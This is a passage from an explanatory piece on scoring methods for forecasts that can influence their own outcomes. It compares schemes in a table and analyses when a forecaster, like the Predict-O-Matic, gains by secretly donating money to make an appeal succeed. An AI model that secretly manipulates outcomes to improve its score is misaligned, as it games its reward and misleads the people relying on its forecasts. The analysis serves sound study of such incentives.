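| Counterfactual scoring | Yes, for forecasts that nobody reads | Yes, if no linked forecast is published | The outcome after each erasure |
| Conditional forecasts with ordinary scores | Not reliably | No, it can favour decisions with predictable results | Which responses carry the forecast's influence |
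| Divergence scoring | Yes, for what the scorer observes | Yes, all accurate forecasts tie | Several independent outcomes under the same forecast |
| Random decisions with reweighted scores | Yes, for every action | Yes | The exact probability of each action |
| Competition | Yes, for the action taken | Yes, if the forecasters have the same information | The forecasts and the outcome of the action taken |
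| Payment in utility | Only with an added bonus | No, it favours what the decision-maker wants | The decision-maker's utility |
| Short lead times | Yes, approximately | No, but the forecaster has little influence | How quickly people respond |

Most of these methods address only the influence of the forecast itself. Suppose the forecaster could secretly donate enough money to guarantee the appeal's success. Under counterfactual scoring, the donation would reduce its expected loss on erased forecasts from 0.25 to zero. The forecaster would also have a reason to donate under conditional forecasts, reweighted scores or short lead times. Rewarding it according to the decision-maker's utility would encourage the donation if the decision-maker wanted the appeal to succeed.

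Competition removes this incentive only if the rivals know about the donation. If they do, everyone forecasts success and nobody gains, but if a rival still forecasts a 0.6 chance of success, the donor gains 0.16. The economist in the Predict-O-Matic story raised the same problem.

Under divergence scoring, a forecaster that knows the appeal's true probability gains nothing by donating, because its expected loss is zero either way. But a forecaster that doesn't know the probability can still gain by controlling the outcome, just as the agent unsure about its coin could remove its expected divergence by swapping in a two-headed coin.
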